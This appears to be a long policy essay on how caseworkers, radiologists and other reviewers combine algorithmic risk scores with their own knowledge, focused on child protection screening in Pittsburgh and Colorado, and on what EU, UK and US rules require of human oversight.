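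The earlier example of the Colorado score shows why this goes wrong. The score implies a 14 per cent chance of removal. Suppose a worker's own estimate is 39 per cent. The right estimate is 39 per cent if the worker's is higher because of a serious new allegation that the tool lacks, but 14 per cent if it is higher because of a parent's criminal record that the tool already includes. A worker who always uses a weight of one half will estimate about 27 per cent in both cases, which is too low for the first family and too high for the second. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the second family would be investigated by mistake.

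Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They confirmed that people tend to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, and found that this increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, they told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This helped people to judge when to depart from its predictions and reduced their error by 25 per cent. In a third experiment, they steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for information it lacked, which reduced error by 34 per cent.

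This is encouraging evidence for listing a model's inputs, since people benefited without learning any of the weights. It is harder to reconcile with the house-price experiment, where naming the missing facts brought no clear improvement. Holstein's participants may have gained less because they had already learned from feedback what the model was missing, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

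Child protection staff don't always average their own view with the score. Teams in Douglas County usually kept their view when a score contradicted it, which amounts to giving their own view a weight close to one. The Pittsburgh screener who felt obliged to follow a high score gave their own view a weight close to zero. Either way, it is a mistake for workers to give their own view the same weight whether or not they know something that the records lack.

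### Professionals who count the same evidence twice

Volunteers might combine information badly because they lack training. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. They saw some cases with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The history contained the treating doctor's reasons for the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The researchers judged each diagnosis against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

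The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' assessments about 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which corresponds to the phone call at a child protection hotline, reduced their average error slightly, by 4 per cent.

The AI's predictions had no average effect because they improved some diagnoses and made others worse. They helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the diagnoses of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who combined the information correctly would not lose accuracy this way, because they could ignore unhelpful predictions.

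Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by two errors in how radiologists updated their beliefs. In a simplified form, their model of a radiologist is

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b.

If b were 1, the radiologists would have given the AI's prediction its full weight. The estimated value was lower, so they gave the prediction too little weight. They also used the wrong likelihood ratio, because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

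In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50 per cent, which is odds of 1. The AI then gives a prediction that is four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. Among patients whose X-rays show a similar shadow, however, the prediction is only 1.5 times as common in those with the disease, so the correct new probability is 60 per cent. A radiologist who ignores this overlap and treats the prediction as independent of their own reading will reach 80 per cent. One who also underweights the prediction, with b at one half, will reach 67 per cent. The two errors partly cancel here, but they don't always. Agarwal and colleagues prove that ignoring the overlap can make the AI's help harmful, but underweighting alone cannot.

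Screeners in Pittsburgh face a similar overlap. They read a family's history before opening a score based largely on that history, and they hear the allegation, whose type is also an input to the model. The radiologists were paid professionals doing familiar work, so job training alone probably does not prevent the mistake. The experiment did not test whether a warning about the overlap would help. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should currently go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it. They also calculate that if radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

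The radiologists' impressions would not have revealed the problem. Of the 104 who commented on the AI tool, 57 called it helpful and only 2 seemed confused by it, according to a language model that classified the comments.

In a later experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people made too little use of AI predictions mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI. This is a problem for prompts about missing facts, because telling overconfident workers that the score leaves something out gives them another reason to stick to their first impression, even if they don't know the missing fact either.

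### Explaining one recommendation

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with advice from an AI. Explanations of individual predictions raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

Explanations improved the students' accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it by almost the same amount when the AI was wrong. This suggests that the explanations made the students more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. Such explanations would improve overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 52 per cent of the time, as many tools would be. But agencies keep a person in the process largely to catch the tool's errors, and the explanations made the students worse at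 catching them.

An explanation of the brothers' score might list a short history with the agency and no recent jail stays in the family. Both could be true and make a low score seem reasonable, but neither would prompt the screener to ask why the boys had started coming to school hungry. Explanations can still expose some mistakes in the records, such as the past referrals that the AFST failed to count in its first 17 months.

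### Practice with child protection cases

Agencies can also let workers learn about a tool's gaps through practice. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment with this approach in child maltreatment screening, run by some of the researchers who had interviewed the Pittsburgh screeners. Novices made a quick series of practice decisions with an AI's predictions, and their mistakes had no consequences for any family. The cases included written accounts that the AI model could not use.

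The training aimed to teach what the researchers call critical use, the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that only the person using it has. They defined success by how people reason because no outcome in the data, including removal from home, could be treated as the correct answer.

After practising, the novices disagreed with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations show that they used the written accounts to learn when to rely on its predictions. This experiment is closer to hotline work than the others, and it suggests that people can start to learn this skill quickly.

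The novices' decisions did not necessarily improve by becoming more like those of experienced workers. The novices may have learned to use useful information that the score lacked, or to reweigh facts that it already included, as experienced staff sometimes do. Experienced workers' overrides in Pittsburgh had a mixed record, so agencies should check such overrides before teaching newcomers to imitate them.

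### From house prices to a hotline

Once a house has sold, its price is known, whereas screeners rarely get comparable feedback. This could make prompts either more or less useful to screeners. Holstein and colleagues expect prompts to matter more where people get no feedback and face hundreds of facts, because workers there can't easily discover what a model lacks. But participants also learned from feedback how far to adjust, and presumably learned from it to stop using the type of heating. A screener who reads that the score leaves out the caller's account must still guess whether that account raises a 14 per cent risk to 18 per cent or to 39 per cent.

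Participants in the house-price experiments were also given the missing facts, such as a materials rating of 8 out of 10 or the photograph. At a hotline, somebody has to find the fact first. A prompt could lead the screener to ring the teacher back, ask who is at home in the afternoons, and learn about the grandmother. The experiments measured only how people used facts they already had, so they could have missed the main benefit of a prompt. They also left out its main drawback, which is the time a call takes while other referrals wait.

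Choosing what to put in the prompt is also difficult. Holstein and colleagues point out that nobody can test a fact against the score if no database holds it, so an agency may not know whether the model already reflects that fact indirectly. They also warn that drawing attention to personal impressions could strengthen bias, for example when a doctor has to read the emotions of a patient from a different background. Prompting a screener to ask whether another adult feeds the children is probably safer than prompting them to consider how the mother sounded.

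Real training is often like the single notice, which may have harmed less experienced people. The single training session in Douglas County left some caseworkers unsure what went into the score. With reminders beside every score, caseworkers wouldn't have to rely on memory, but someone would have to update the reminders whenever the model changed, as the AFST did when it began to use the type of allegation.

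Grimon and Mills caution that findings from medical trials and online experiments may not transfer to complex social policy settings. Haim and Vaithianathan's comparison of morning and afternoon meetings can't show whether they transfer because, like the randomised trials, it did not vary what managers told staff about the tool.

The volunteers were also free to act on what they knew. They had no monthly meetings about how often they departed from the model's price, and the software didn't enter that price by default. A reminder about missing data would not help a Pittsburgh supervisor who already knows what information the score leaves out but feels pressure to follow it.

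## What the evidence means for human oversight

Most laws on automated decisions rely on a human reviewer to catch a tool's mistakes. To do that, reviewers need facts that the score leaves out or gets wrong, time to look into them, and the authority to act on them. Current rules are much clearer about reviewers' authority than about the facts and time they need.

### What the EU AI Act will require

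The EU AI Act contains one of the most detailed legal descriptions of a reviewer's job, though it does not apply in Pittsburgh or Colorado. It sets duties for providers, who develop high-risk AI systems, and for deployers, the organisations that use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page (text as of 27 July 2026), providers must supply the system in a form that lets reviewers understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Deployers must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority and give them "the necessary support", according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

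A reviewer must therefore know about the tool, but neither article requires any knowledge of the person being scored. An agency could train its staff well on a tool's weaknesses and still show them only the score. "Support" could include enough time, but the text sets no minimum.

These duties were due to apply to public services from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for amending the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public services, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's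 *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Public authorities may have longer for tools they already use. The legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives 2 August 2030 as their final deadline.

The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. A single training session like the one in Douglas County would meet the new duty more easily than the old one.

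It is unclear whether the Act would treat a European version of the AFST as high-risk. Annex III covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include social assistance, housing support and childcare among these services, but an investigation is not a service that parents apply for. The Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples such as ranking applicants for social housing and allocating hours of home care, none of which involves screening reports of child maltreatment. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive, so a tool that also decided which families received help might still be high-risk.

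The draft guidelines are clearer about employment offices. They treat a tool that matches job-seekers with vacancies as high-risk even when caseworkers make the decisions using its output, because caseworkers may rely heavily on that output to get through large numbers of applications. Annex III also lists tools that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which would cover many tools for grading domestic violence reports.

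One of the Commission's exemptions covers tools that only summarise medical reports for a case handler, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information before deciding on a benefit. An agency that bought such a tool because its case handlers had no time to read the reports would struggle to meet that condition.

### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. European data protection authorities explained in 2018 guidelines that the article still applies if a human's involvement is only a token step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider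 all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to a credit score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender could not explain how the agency had calculated the score.

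By this reasoning, Allegheny's high-risk protocol might count as an automated decision if the county were in Europe, because the software enters a default that supervisors left in place about three quarters of the time under version 1. The score in the Colorado trial probably would not, because teams there did not investigate more high-scoring children when they could see the score. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, and courts may treat a score differently when an agency produces it for its own staff.

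Under Article 22, if staff play a real part in a decision, the agency does not have to offer the article's safeguards, such as the right to contest the decision. The family then depends on the reviewer to notice what the family might have pointed out itself.

The EU is revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

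The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already explained in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that for involvement to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider the input data and other factors, and that they need the authority to go against the recommendation. The guidance comes closest to requiring information beyond the score, but it is not law, and the regulator put it under review after the Act passed.

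### Rules in the United States

No general federal law specifies what the human reviewer of a county's risk score must know. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to train the people who operate high-impact AI, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum covers federal agencies' own use of AI, so it does not apply to a county hotline.

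A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to list their AI systems and assess them for unlawful discrimination, but these requirements do not specify what information a caseworker must see. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that covered essential government services, but legislators postponed it the following year.

A screening process can include several human steps and still lack information. *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, an October 2026 memorandum from the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, describes an intake tool that produces automated screening recommendations, followed by consultation and a final decision. It lists a failure to link repeated reports among the common criticisms of the process. If that criticism is right, staff with full authority to reject a recommendation may not know that someone called about the same child last month.

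| Rule | Facts beyond the score | Time to use them | Authority to depart from the score | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The tool's limitations, but no facts about the person | "Necessary support", with no minimum | Yes | Applies to public services from December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | All relevant data, under the 2018 guidelines | No minimum | Yes, under the guidelines | In force, with changes under negotiation |
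| UK law and guidance | Input data and other factors, under the guidance | No minimum | Yes, under the guidance | Law in force, guidance under review |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Training to interpret the output | No minimum | Human oversight and intervention | Federal agencies only |

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) argues that such policies can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies that banned fully automated decisions, insisted that staff keep their discretion, or required human input to be "meaningful". He found that they all depended on people being able to judge an algorithm's output well, although research suggests that people often follow bad advice and reject good advice.

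Green also argues that these policies make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a tool by pointing to the person who has the final say. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, even though they didn't design the tool or choose to buy it.

*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) reported researchers' finding that scores from Allegheny County's AFST would have marked 32.5 per cent of Black children for "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 per cent of white children. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's Department of Human Services, called this a hypothetical scenario far removed from how staff used the tool, and the county stressed that staff could always override it. This was a fair reply to anyone who thought the tool decided alone, but it depended on staff feeling free to override the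 tool, and some of them felt pressure to keep overrides down.

Green wants agencies, before they adopt a tool, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that their staff can oversee it as the policy assumes. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

### When workers do catch errors

Much of the evidence supports Green's doubts. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the radiologists were no more accurate on average with the AI's help. But the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong, because about one in ten of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and Pittsburgh screeners investigated many families whose scores were too low because of a software fault.

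In the successful cases, workers had information that did not pass through the tool. The screeners could open the original records and had practice in reading them. When a fact came from outside the records, as with the father in jail, staff could check it.

Workers also had to be free to act on what they knew. They seem to have corrected understated scores better than false high-risk notices, perhaps because they needed a supervisor's approval to override a notice.

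None of these conditions guarantees better decisions. The emergency doctors in the study by Alur and colleagues had extra information and the authority to use it, but still made more errors than a simple rule. Workers also need to know what the score already includes and to learn how earlier decisions turned out. No study has varied all these conditions separately, so nobody knows which matters most.

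A defender of human oversight could also object that Green makes the wrong comparison. Screeners without a tool are inconsistent too, and the teams in the Colorado trial seem to have protected children better with a score than without one, even though they often didn't follow it. This is a good reason to allow some tools, but it doesn't undermine Green's demand for evidence, because the county learned from a trial that its arrangement worked. That demand is hard to meet before adoption, since an agency can't fully test how its staff will use a tool until they start using it. A limited trial before full adoption would be a sensible compromise.

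### Telling staff what the score covers

An agency could start by giving staff a list of the information the tool includes and lacks. Some Pittsburgh staff did not know that the score had used the type of allegation since 2018. In one forecasting experiment, a list of the algorithm's inputs reduced people's errors by a quarter. A useful list would cover the facts that screeners hear. These examples use the documentation for version 2 of the AFST.

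| What the screener learns | Does the score include it? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The father spent three months in the county jail this year | Yes | Do not raise the risk again for the jail stay |
| The father spent three months in another county's jail | No | Check it, then consider a higher risk |
| The caller alleges physical maltreatment | Yes, as a category | Adjust only for details, such as the child's own account |
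| The mother pays privately for addiction treatment | No | Ask how it is going before adjusting either way |
| The grandmother cooks for the children every day | No | Confirm it, then consider a lower risk |

The main argument against a list of the information a tool leaves out is that staff may use it as an excuse to dismiss scores. Douglas County caseworkers mentioned missing context mostly when they disagreed with a score, and an official list would make that easier. A list can also go out of date, and an old one is worse than none if it leads staff to adjust for something the tool's new version counts. Both problems seem manageable if the list appears next to the score, shows the tool's version number, and includes the facts already counted as well as the missing ones.

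Managers in Allegheny did not cover the tool's features in staff training because they feared that screeners would manipulate the inputs. But screeners control few of the inputs, and some experimented with the tool anyway to find out how the inputs affected the score. Veale (2019) similarly argues, in the draft *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, that secrecy is a poor way to prevent stigma or misunderstanding among the public, because people form their own theories about such systems whether or not they know how they work. His report concerned a different Allegheny model, which selects new mothers for offers of voluntary help.

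The county could publish the list and watch for manipulation by having the software record each time someone changes the allegation or removes a relative and runs the tool again. If staff were steering scores away from the high-risk protocol, reruns would lower scores from 18 to 17 much more often than they raised them from 17 to 18. Some changes would be honest corrections, so an unusual pattern would be a reason to read the files but wouldn't prove cheating.

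### Letting staff correct wrong inputs

Staff can see from a list of features which facts the tool lacks, but not that a family's four past referrals have entered the model as zero. They would need to see the values used for that family to catch such an error, as De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested after studying the AFST's software fault. The county told the Associated Press that the fault had sometimes produced wrong scores for more than two years, longer than the 17 months the researchers studied.

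When a record is wrong, correcting it is better than overriding the score. An override fixes one decision, but the error goes on to affect the next referral and perhaps a sibling's score. A log of corrections can also expose a wider fault. One missing referral might be a typing error, but the county would have reason to check its software if it found fifty in a month.

However, staff who can change inputs can also manipulate them, and a busy hotline does not have time to check dozens of values for each family. The county could reduce both problems by showing only the inputs that affect a score most and having a separate data team make the changes. The screener would report the error, the team would check the source, and both the old and new scores would stay in the file. In urgent cases, the supervisor could decide without waiting for a new score.

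Correcting the tool's data works only for facts that the tool has a field for. If the screener learns that the grandmother cooks every afternoon, there is no value to correct, so the screener should record the fact and consider it in the decision.

### Recording reasons and reading the override rate

Allegheny already requires staff to give written reasons for screening out high-risk referrals. Studying those reasons could show which kinds of override work. But staff have to explain their decisions only when they disagree with the default. An agency could spread the burden of explanation more equally by also asking for reasons in a random sample of decisions that followed the score.

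The form could have fields for what the worker learned, how they know it, and whether the score already includes it. This would help separate facts the score may already include, such as "the parents' drug use is in the past", from new information, such as "the father moved out in March, confirmed by the school". Workers may still give a respectable reason for a decision they made on instinct, but comparing the reasons with later outcomes offers some protection against that.

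Managers may prefer a simpler measure, the share of scores that staff override. This rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right, although a low rate looks like trust in the tool. Suppose two offices each handle 100 referrals, with a yes-or-no outcome that everyone later learns. The first office overrides the tool 5 times and is right once, so it makes three more mistakes than the tool would have made. The second overrides it 20 times and is right 12 times, so it makes four fewer. Managers who rewarded a low override rate would favour the first office, even though its overrides led to more mistakes.

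The rate is still useful as a warning. A sudden rise may mean the software has developed a fault, and a steady fall may mean staff have given up challenging it. Managers should ask why in either case. Setting a target for the rate would make it unreliable, because staff would start making decisions to meet the target.

### An override audit with invented numbers

To find out whether overrides work, a county could compare them with what happened to the children. Imagine 200 referrals that all scored 18 and that supervisors screened out against the high-risk default. In 100 of them, the worker recorded a specific reassuring fact, such as a relative who had moved in to look after the children. In the other 100, nobody gave a reason. The county then checks hospital records for serious injuries over the next year and finds 3 injured children in the first group and 9 in the second. (For simplicity,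 each referral concerns one child.)

The gap is six percentage points, but such small numbers could easily differ by chance. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of children harmed and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Here it is √(0.03 × 0.97/100 + 0.09 × 0.91/100), or about 3.3 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −0.5 to 12.5 points. The county could not rule out that the recorded facts made no difference. With 400 referrals in each group and the same rates of harm, the interval would narrow to about 2.7 to 9.3 points, which excludes zero.

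Allegheny would need about three years to collect 800 overrides with the same score. The county received 15,768 referrals in 2017, and in the later period that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied, about 82 per cent of referrals were of the type the AFST scores. If the high-risk protocol covers 24 per cent of those and supervisors override a quarter, the county has roughly 775 overrides a year, or about 260 at each of the scores 18, 19 and 20. By comparing referrals within each score and then combining the results, the county could have enough in little more than a year, plus the year of follow-up. These percentages come from different periods, so the estimate is rough.

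An investigation may itself prevent an injury. Neither group of families in this audit was investigated at the time, so the effect of an initial investigation cannot explain the gap between them.

The groups may still have differed from the start. Workers who write down specific facts may be generally more careful or have had calmer shifts, and the families in their cases might have done better even without the reassuring fact. If so, the comparison would exaggerate the value of the recorded facts.

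Selection could also hide that value. Supervisors may screen out a serious allegation only when they have a strongly reassuring fact, but screen out mild allegations without giving a reason. Families with a recorded fact would then have started at higher risk than those without one. Even if both groups later had the same rate of harm, the facts might have helped supervisors identify the safer families among the more worrying calls.

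The county can reduce these biases by comparing referrals that involve the same type of allegation, and decisions made by the same worker. It should also track what happens to families afterwards, since a family may face an investigation after a second call, and some parents are less likely than others to take an injured child to hospital. In a stronger design, the county would send a random sample of overrides to a second reviewer, who could ask for a home visit. This would show whether a second review protects children, but some families would receive visits they would otherwise have avoided.

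The audit leaves out families whom staff screened in, so it can't show how many investigations were unnecessary. It also can't establish whether a 3 per cent risk of serious injury is low enough to leave a family alone. Supervisors could still use it to learn whether children tend to be safer when staff give a particular kind of reason for an override, such as a custody dispute or an old criminal record. This information would make the county's planned feedback to staff on their overrides much more useful.

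### What families can learn and contest

Parents often know the missing facts, but screeners usually make their recommendation before anyone has spoken to the parents. The Associated Press reported in April 2022 that families in Allegheny could not learn their scores afterwards. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in Pittsburgh, said some clients had asked her whether the system was watching them because they had used public assistance, and that she could not answer. When a judge demanded one family's score, the county resisted, saying it did not want the score to influence the case.

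The county had a reasonable argument for keeping the AFST score from being used in court as evidence against a parent. The AFST predicts whether a court will remove the child, so a judge who relied on it would be relying partly on a forecast of what judges do. The score is also easy to misread. The ACLU points out that children with the highest score enter foster care less than half the time, which may surprise someone who hears that a child is in the top five per cent for risk. These are weaker reasons for withholding the score from the parent's lawyer, who might discover from it that the case began with another person's records.

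Dalton gave a different reason for keeping scores from parents. She worried that families would avoid services they needed if they knew that using them could affect a score. This could happen, but the county publishes the model's data sources, so families can already learn that treatment records count. Frank's clients suspected that public assistance raised their scores, and an explanation might have reassured them, because the county had removed benefit records from the model in 2018.

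Dalton also argued that a family whose case reaches court has a lawyer, a judge and evidence on both sides. Most investigations never reach court, and an unnecessary one can be frightening even if it ends with no action. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that the hotline decision matters most because contact with an investigator raises the chance of removal.

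Other agencies differed on whether to share scores with families. In 2022, Larimer County in Colorado was testing a tool modelled on Allegheny's and planned to share scores if it adopted the tool. One of its managers called withholding scores unethical. Douglas County said it would give families their scores on request. Oregon did not share scores from its statewide tool, which it stopped using later that year.

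The University of Iowa's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026) describes a framework by Aislinn Conrad, a social work researcher and former child protection investigator. Conrad argues that families should understand why an algorithm flagged them and be able to contest the decision. In Europe, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions with serious effects. Whether either article would help a family under investigation depends on whether child protection screening counts as high-risk, which is unsettled.

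To contest a decision, a family needs to know more than the score. In the ACLU's view, a tool that uses facts families cannot change gives them no meaningful recourse. A parent who learned of such a fact could not remove it, but could point out that it belonged to somebody else, that the father no longer lived in the home, or that the treatment had ended well. Correcting an error would change the score, and the other details would give the supervisor a reason to depart from it.

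Timing is an obstacle to disclosure. If the agency told parents about a high score before the first visit, a dangerous parent might pressure a child to keep quiet. A detailed explanation could also reveal who made the report. The first visit seems a better moment, because the investigator is there to ask questions, but Allegheny's investigators do not see the score. The county would have to give them at least the records behind it, or have someone else go through those records with the family. For families the county screens out, disclosure would sometimes mean telling parents about a report they had never heard of.

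Agencies could also give families a way to get help that does not depend on the score. For the Allegheny programme for new mothers, Veale recommended letting health workers use their own judgement to include families the model missed, for example because they had just moved to the county and had no records there. This does not carry over directly to investigations, which are compulsory, but an agency could let a parent ask for support without waiting for a report, or ask for a fresh decision after supplying new facts.

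An agency unwilling to release scores could begin by showing families the records used to calculate them and offering a simple way to correct mistakes. Parents would not learn how much each record counted, which would make the model harder to challenge, but most parents can more easily say who lives in their home than dispute a statistical weight. The mother of the two hungry brothers could then explain that their father had moved out, that she had started working nights, and that their grandmother now came to cook.
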